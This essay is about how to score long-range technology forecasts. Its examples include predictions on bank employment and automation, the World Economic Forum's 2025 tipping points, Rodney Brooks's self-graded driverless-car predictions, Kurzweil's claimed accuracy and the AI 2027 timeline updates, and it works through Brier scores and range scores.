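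The US forecast is easy to score because Ghose and colleagues named their source, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of jobs at banks and other lenders. That count was still around 2.6 million in 2025. The forecast missed by about 800,000 jobs, and a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right. The European forecast is harder to score because it covered the 28 countries then in the European Union, which Britain has since left.

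Banks did close branches. The US had more than 90,000 at the peak in 2010 and roughly 20,000 fewer by 2023, according to the Richmond Fed. But it was a mistake to assume that total employment would fall with them. In Marketplace's *Bank jobs and branches in decline* (2016), the financial analyst Karen Petrou doubted Citi's figure because customers often prefer to ask about a new product in person. Citi's own report contained evidence for her view, including a survey in which two thirds of Americans had opened their current account in person.

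All three of these forecasts concerned software, and all were too high, although forecasters have generally done well on information technology. Here, forecasters misjudged whether customers would switch and whether institutions would reorganise. The technology itself mostly worked, as robo-advisers can run a sensible portfolio and blockchains can record transactions. Because these are famous failures, they can't provide a base rate for financial forecasts in general.

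### Cash machines and tellers

People who think automation doesn't destroy jobs often cite bank tellers. *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (Conversable Economist, 2015) recounts the economist James Bessen's finding that the number of US tellers held steady and even rose slightly as cash machines spread. The number of tellers is the number of branches multiplied by the average number of tellers in each, and cash machines increased the first while reducing the second.

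Suppose a bank has 1,200 tellers, 12 in each of its 100 branches. Cash machines cut the number needed to eight per branch. Branches are now cheaper to run, so the bank opens 50 more, and 150 branches with eight tellers each again employ 1,200 people. Looser rules on where US banks could open branches also helped them expand. The number of branches rose by 15% between 1991 and 1997, to 60,300, although it fell by 15% in California (San Francisco Fed, 1999). Other bank workers did less well. The Cleveland Fed's *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997) describes a considerable fall in total bank employment over the previous decade, while the industry grew strongly.

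Then customers began to bank online and by phone, which left them little reason to visit a branch. If the bank in the example closes 30 of its 150 branches, 240 tellers lose their jobs, and this time no new branches make up for the loss. Ghose and colleagues show that teller numbers peaked in 2007 and had fallen 15% by 2014. University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine* gives a further fall of 15% between 2022 and 2023 alone. That is suspiciously fast and may be a misreading of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection for the whole decade from 2022.

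In 2007, decades after the first cash machines, the pessimists seemed to have been wrong about bank tellers. Teller employment did eventually fall, as they had predicted, but mostly because of a different technology. Today's growing demand for radiologists could also be an early phase before a decline.

### Announced cuts and measured savings

Bank executives now speak openly about AI and jobs, but some of their forecasts are harder to test than others. *Bankerna varnar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon has said AI will eliminate jobs and that Citigroup's Jane Fraser has said her bank will no longer need some roles. The head of NatWest said AI would change the bank's workforce but didn't say whether the workforce would shrink, so no result in 2036 could prove him wrong (PYMNTS, *NatWest CEO Says AI Will Take Over Some Existing Banking Roles*, 2026).

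The most detailed recent announcement came from Barclays in October 2026. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the bank will cut 5,000 jobs, about 5% of its staff, and expects gross savings of £1.1 billion next year. About 60% of the cuts are in support functions, including software development. For the job cuts alone to produce these savings, each job would have to cost £220,000 a year, which is implausibly high for support staff, so much of the money must come from elsewhere. The chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake", and the union Unite called it an excuse.

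In late 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that more than 200,000 European banking jobs could be at risk over five years. That is 7% of the 2.9 million people Citi counted in 2015, or about 1.4% a year. If European banks now employ only 2 million, it is about 2% a year. They were already losing about 2% a year before Citi's forecast, when generative AI didn't exist. Unless Morgan Stanley meant losses on top of that trend, its forecast implies that AI will have little effect on the total.

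Adding up announcements is a poor way to check any of this. Cameron dates Standard Chartered's plan to cut 7,000 jobs to about September 2026, but *From mild to wild* (Norman, 2026) was already discussing the bank's cuts in June, so a careless count could include them twice. Such counts also miss jobs that banks never fill. *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reports that some banks have frozen hiring in areas where they use AI.

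Savings should eventually appear in a bank's cost-to-income ratio, which is its running costs divided by its income. A bank with costs of £15 billion and income of £25 billion has a ratio of 60%. Saving £1.1 billion would lower the ratio to 55.6%, but if pay rises and software bills add £0.8 billion, it falls only to 58.8%. If the bank instead saves nothing and its income grows by 5%, perhaps because interest rates rose, the ratio falls further, to 57.1%. A forecaster therefore needs separate figures for costs, income and headcount, and should include contractors in the headcount, since a bank can cut staff and rehire them as contractors.

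Without such figures, a forecast can be impossible to judge even after its period has ended. Accenture estimated that automation could save North American banks more than $70 billion through 2025, according to UC Davis. This was an estimate of possible savings, and no bank reports how much of them it achieved.

Regulators have better data on use than on savings. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, 75% of firms used AI. They reported some of the largest benefits in data analysis and in fighting fraud and money laundering. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey is now old for a fast-moving technology, and its 75% figure counts a firm with one fraud model the same as a firm that has rebuilt its call centre around AI.

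### Why good data isn't enough

Finance has two big advantages in adopting AI. Its products are already digital, so a bank can change how it answers customers without building anything physical. It also has plenty of data, though the data is more useful in some areas than in others. Customers usually report a fraudulent card payment within weeks, so a bank soon learns whether its fraud model was right. A mortgage may take years to default, so a lender learns much more slowly whether its credit model works.

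Credit also carries more legal risk. US lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, and supervisors expect banks to test and document the models they rely on. An AI system that predicts defaults slightly better but whose decisions the bank can't explain may be worth less to it than a simpler model. Fewer such rules apply to a customer service chatbot, but the bank is still responsible for what the chatbot tells people.

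Old systems slow change in finance. CHESS was about 25 years old and written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and ASX tried for five years to replace it without success. AI that writes and translates code should make such projects cheaper, but hundreds of brokers will still need to test the new system and switch on the same day.

Even successful adoption may not produce the gain a forecaster expects, particularly in trading. Suppose one of ten similar funds buys an AI system for £2 million a year and uses it to earn £10 million more, mostly at the other nine funds' expense. Once all ten have the system, none has an advantage, and together they are £20 million a year worse off. A forecaster who multiplied the first fund's £8 million profit by ten would have predicted an £80 million gain for the industry. Society may still gain something from more accurate prices or cheaper trading,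 but nobody can use the first fund's profit to work out how much.

Competition can also hide a social gain. According to Morningstar, the large robo-advisers Betterment and Wealthfront charge 0.25% a year. If customers with $700 billion pay that instead of 1% to a human adviser, they save over $5 billion a year, which appears in the industry's accounts as lost revenue.

### A question for 2036

Citi's forecast failed, but its measure is worth using again. The forecast question is how many people US banks and other lenders will employ in December 2036 for every 100 they employed in December 2026.

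| | |
|---|---|
| Measure | Jobs in "credit intermediation and related activities", with December 2026 set to 100 |
| Source | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers, after revisions, or its quarterly census if the survey stops |
| No-change baseline | 100 |
| Trend baseline | 94 |
| Forecast | Median 88, with an 80% chance of 65–105 |
| Comparison | 94, adjusted if mortgage lending is unusually high or low |
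| Judge | Two named labour economists, with a third to break ties |

The trend baseline continues the average decline since the peak before the 2008 financial crisis, when these firms employed 2.9 million people. Starting from a peak exaggerates the decline, and employment has hardly fallen since 2015. The forecast is a judgement call. It is lower than the trend because AI can do much more of a bank's office work than software could in 2016, and it implies an AI effect of 6 points. A result of 70 would mean that Citi predicted the size of the fall correctly but expected it eleven years too soon.

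The total will be a weak guide at first. Steady progress towards 88 would put it at 96 in December 2029, and the trend would put it at 98. A slump in mortgage lending could easily cause that difference. Hiring should change sooner. If banks' recruitment of people under 25 falls much faster than that of other employers while lending grows, the forecast should move down. Barclays provides another check. Its staff should fall from about 100,000 to about 95,000 by the end of the programme, and its costs in pounds should fall too. If its headcount falls but its costs don't, the bank will have replaced salaries with other expenses.

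## Scoring the forecast and the forecaster

Once a judge has ruled on a forecast, researchers need a score to compare it with other forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, they usually use the Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome. Tetlock and colleagues used it to score forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

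### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but states probability *q*. If the event happens, the score is (1 − *q*)², and if it doesn't, the score is *q*². The forecaster can therefore expect a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 90% and 0.30 by saying 100%. Without the squares, exaggerating would lower the expected error, from 0.42 for saying 70% to 0.30 for saying 100%.

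A Brier score means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. If only one in ten of the events on a list happens, someone who says 0% every time scores 0.10, which looks superb next to 0.25 but took no thought. Skill measures the improvement over a baseline method like this one:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A forecaster who scores 0.08 on that list has a skill of 20% relative to the rule "nothing happens". A forecaster who only matches the rule has zero skill, and one who does worse than it has negative skill.

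### Ranges and dates

Forecasts of quantities need a different score. A good one for an 80% range is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If US bank employment in 2036 turns out to be 88, the range given earlier, 65–105, scores 40, while a narrower range of 85–95 scores 10. If the result is 70, the first range still scores 40, but the narrower one scores 10 + 10 × 15, or 160.

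With the factor of ten, forecasters again score best by reporting the range they believe. Lowering the bottom of the range by one point adds one point to the width, but it cuts the penalty by ten points whenever the outcome falls below the range. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome is above 10%, so the best place for the bottom is the 10% mark, where the bottom of an 80% range belongs. For quantities that people misjudge by a factor of 30, such as carbon capture, it is better to score the logarithms, because otherwise one very large miss will outweigh all the other scores.

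Forecasts of dates are hard to score because an event that hasn't happened yet has no timing error. The simplest solution is to ask for probabilities at several dates and score each one separately, which works even if the event never happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50% by 2033 and 80% by 2036, and it arrives in 2034. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04, for an average score of 0.11. A forecaster who said 50%, 80% and 90% for the same dates would average 0.30, which is worse.

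### A ten-year set that has come due

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports a March 2015 survey of executives and experts in information and communications technology. The survey asked when each of 21 "tipping points" would occur, with answers ranging from "it has already happened" to "never", and received 816 responses. A table gives the share who expected each tipping point by 2025.

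Eight of the 21 are scored below, treating each share as a probability.

| Tipping point | Share expecting it by 2025 | Happened by the end of 2025? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78.2% | No | 0.61 |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | No | 0.57 |
| Blockchains store 10% of world GDP | 57.9% | No | 0.34 |
| A government collects tax via a blockchain | 73.1% | Yes | 0.07 |
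| 90% of people have regular internet access | 78.8% | No | 0.62 |
| An implantable mobile phone is on sale | 81.7% | No | 0.67 |
| A patient receives a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | No | 0.58 |
| People make more trips by car sharing than in private cars | 67.2% | No | 0.45 |
| **Average** | | | **0.49** |

Driverless cars fell short of their threshold by the widest margin. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) quotes estimates that Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, had 1,836 cars in five cities in August 2025. The threshold was a tenth of the about 260 million cars in the US, or 26 million, which is roughly 14,000 times Waymo's fleet.

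For blockchain, the Forum had compared the value of all bitcoin with world GDP. At the end of 2025, all cryptocurrencies together were worth about $3 trillion, less than 3% of world GDP. About three quarters of the world's people were online.

Two verdicts are open to dispute. Ohio began to let businesses pay taxes in bitcoin in 2018, but a payment company converted the money into dollars before the state received it. Accounting firms use AI in many audits, so the audit item might count as true if "performed by" means "performed with". It counts as false here because human auditors still run and sign the audits.

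Forecasting 50% for every item would have scored 0.25 on these eight items, and forecasting 0% for every item would have scored 0.125, since one of them happened. The survey's skill is therefore about −1 relative to the 50% forecast and −2.9 relative to the 0% forecast. If the audit item had happened, the survey would have scored 0.43. It could have beaten the 50% forecast only if at least five of the eight items had happened.

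The choice of items could also have biased the result. Of the 13 items left out, six clearly failed, including internet-connected lenses in 10% of reading glasses and 3D printing of 5% of consumer products. The other seven are too vague to judge fairly. One was the first city of more than 50,000 people with no traffic lights. The Forum had smart cities in mind, but Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already met the description in 2015. If all seven count as successes, the survey scores 0.40 over the full list, still much worse than a constant forecast of 50%. But the "nothing happens" forecast then scores 0.38, so its large lead depends on how a judge treats the vague items.

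The shares also aren't quite probabilities, because they count everyone who named a date within ten years, however sure they were. If every respondent had given driverless cars a 60% chance of reaching 10% by 2025, all of them might have named a date before then, and the table would have shown 100%. The 0.49 is therefore the score of a reader who took the shares as probabilities. The World Economic Forum's press release for the survey, *Robots in the Boardroom and Other Technology Tipping Points* (2015), encouraged that reading by calling the liver transplant "likely to become reality by 2024". Counting individual answers avoids the problem, and across the eight items, about 68% of answers were wrong about whether the change would come by 2025.

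Some figures in the original report can also mislead anyone who quotes them. The page on driverless cars gives 79% where the table gives 78.2%, which hardly affects the score. It also gives 2026 as the average year respondents expected these cars, although most expected them by 2025. A few distant dates raised the average. The averages also exclude everyone who answered "never", which was 30.5% of respondents for the first AI on a company's board of directors.

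### Why famous misses prove little

*Deep Shift* is better evidence than the usual collection of embarrassing predictions because the Forum fixed its 21 items before anyone knew the outcomes. People who compile famous misses choose them afterwards. Suppose two forecasters each make 1,000 predictions, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The first has 100 misses and the second has 500, so a critic could list ten bad misses from either, and the two lists would look equally damning.

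Even a complete list of a forecaster's misses isn't enough to judge their accuracy without the probabilities they gave. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes a hundred predictions at 90% should expect about ten to fail. Similarly, lists of sceptics who said that something would never work show that confident people can be wrong in that direction, but not how often.

### Rodney Brooks and the meaning of "driverless"

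On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who also proposed the four time scales for new technology, published dozens of predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He used three kinds of date: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime", which meant not before 2050.

A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before 2028, so it counts as accurate even if the event never happens. By 2023 Brooks had marked 14 of his predictions as accurate, some because nothing had happened by the date, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. Someone who always predicted that nothing would happen would also have been right on every one of his "no earlier than" dates, so those dates alone can't show that Brooks forecasts better than that.

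They can also hide an error that the forecaster admits. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. In his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) marked the prediction as accurate and in the same passage called it "probably wildly optimistic".

Predictions with both an earliest and a latest date are a much better test. Brooks expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week at some point between 2022 and 2026. One of the two companies in that business hasn't flown since June 2024, and in January 2026 the other announced a two-year pause. Brooks conceded he had been too optimistic.

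Brooks's caution about self-driving cars still compares well with others' predictions. His January 2026 scorecard lists 20 predictions about the cars that industry executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. This is also a list of famous misses, but *Deep Shift* supports the same conclusion with a list that nobody chose in hindsight.

The main dispute concerns a driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks people up and drops them off anywhere within its area. Brooks predicted this would arrive no earlier than 2032. At the start of 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he didn't accept that his prediction had failed, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. He created a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what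 he predicted but differ from what companies had promised.

Remote help does matter for Waymo's cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need help on a normal day.

Critics think Brooks grades himself leniently. On the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter complained that his standard is so "broad and ambiguous" that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it (sashank_1509, 2025). A year later, in calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a reader accused him of "rules lawyering". The reader cited official figures of about 10,000 miles between Waymo "disengagements", but another reader pointed out that these exclude remote help.

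The same critic also cited Brooks's prediction that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any US home. Brooks then ruled out small four-legged robots because they are unsafe near children and can't do anything useful, though his original prediction included neither condition. His defenders replied that such robots scramble over clutter instead of finding a way around it.

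Brooks answers that his predictions were about the cars companies were promising in 2018, which would need no human help at all. He argues that people may like what they got, but it isn't what anyone had promised. The original post gives him some support. In it, he wrote that the milestones concern profitable businesses, not demonstrations, and predicted that people would claim things had happened when they hadn't.

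But the wording of the taxi prediction doesn't rule out remote helpers, and an independent judge could reasonably have marked it wrong. Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028, and in the 2026 review he weakened his own case by deciding to count services with remote operators towards that total. To his credit, this makes the 50-city prediction easier to prove wrong. The same definition would probably make the 2032 prediction a miss, although Waymo still chooses some of its own stopping places.

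In that review he also judged seven predictions before their dates, calling six accurate and one (the space flights) too optimistic. Most of these rulings look safe. Waymo was aiming for ten cities by the end of 2026, so it would have to add 40 in 2027 to prove him wrong. Still, marking a prediction as accurate early treats a very likely outcome as certain. Writing "98%" beside it would have been more honest and allowed a Brier score later.

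### How graders reach different verdicts

Self-grading can make a much bigger difference than this. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions have been accurate. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the claim with a breakdown, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The blogger Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and found that 7% were accurate.

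Counting near misses on dates as correct explains little of that difference, since removing the 12 near misses lowers 86% only to 78%. Most of it must come from how the graders read the predictions or from which ones they counted, as the 147 predictions and the Wikipedia list may not be the same set. Luu is also a single grader with a low opinion of Kurzweil's methods, so the 7% isn't an official score either.

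Luu's specific criticisms are more useful than his percentage. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. Luu found that the growth at the time was about 0.2 years a year in the US and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, so it was now 13 years away instead of ten.

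A percentage of correct predictions also ignores difficulty. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100% from Luu, mainly because he makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who make rash ones. The percentage depends on how partial hits are counted, too. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own forecasts, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if partial hits earn nothing and 57% if they earn half a point.

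*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is harder to score because it describes a whole sequence of events, in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Scoring the scenario as a firm prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027 would therefore test a view they didn't hold.

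In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would become 51. The events the scenario places in 2027 would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project sensibly preferred the category average, which was lower, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

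Revising the starting value can also distort the measured pace. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes researchers 1.3 times as productive today and predicts 1.5 times in a year. A year later, better evidence shows that the figure was 1.1 at the start and is now 1.35. It rose by more than predicted (0.25 instead of 0.2), but measured from the original 1.3, it appears to have risen by only a quarter of the predicted amount. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gave a similar explanation in Second Thoughts for a very low grade on research productivity.

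By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But the project had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slower than predicted, so the rise alone doesn't show that reality was catching up with the predictions. The biggest miss was on how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though the project wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey. It also concluded that China had not yet merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

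Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. This calculation covers only one measure and relies on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which outsiders can't fully check. If the estimate is right, their own forecasting model also missed badly, because less than three months earlier it had given such a speed-up a chance of under 4%. Their public record now contains errors in both directions, which readers can see because the forecasts had numbers and dates.

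### What to score before year ten

Nobody should have to wait until 2036 to learn anything about a forecaster, but each way of scoring sooner has a weakness.

Intermediate questions work best when rival forecasts imply different answers, as with the share of working hours in which people use AI. Such questions are good for identifying careless forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Short-run scores may therefore not distinguish serious forecasters from each other, and in that tournament they had no clear link to people's long-run views.

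Dated revisions show how a forecaster responds to evidence. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's dates had moved later during 2025, so its revisions have gone both ways. That is a good sign, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. The direction of Kurzweil's revisions to his date for life expectancy, by contrast, has been predictable.

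If forecasters can revise their forecasts, the score should cover the whole period, or people will wait until the answer is obvious. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance for four years and 80% for the next six, and then it happens. The average Brier score over the ten years is (4 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.04) ÷ 10, or 0.28. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% throughout, even though the final forecast was good. Readers also need the original version of each forecast. Brooks's first post put a limited driverless taxi service at no earlier than 2022, but his later tables have 2021. The change is probably a slip, but nobody would notice it without an archived copy.

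Independent judges aren't tempted to grade their own forecasts kindly, but they have opinions of their own. One safeguard is to have them state in advance what evidence would change their verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment of an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, did this for each verdict. It rated three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade. Another safeguard is to have two judges rule separately, without seeing the forecaster's probabilities, and to publish how often they disagree.

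When a question won't resolve for decades, organisers can ask each person to predict the median answer of a separate panel of skilled forecasters, and score that prediction immediately. If the panel is careful and nobody can coordinate with it, the best way to predict its answer is usually to think hard about the question.

Scoring forecasters by how closely they match a panel penalises anyone who knows better than the panel. In 2022 a panel of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Scored against that forecast, someone who said 50% would have received 0.23, and someone who copied the panel would have received a perfect 0. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so their Brier scores based on the actual outcome would have been 0.25 and 0.95. Organisers should therefore replace panel-based scores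 with outcome-based ones as soon as the outcome is known.
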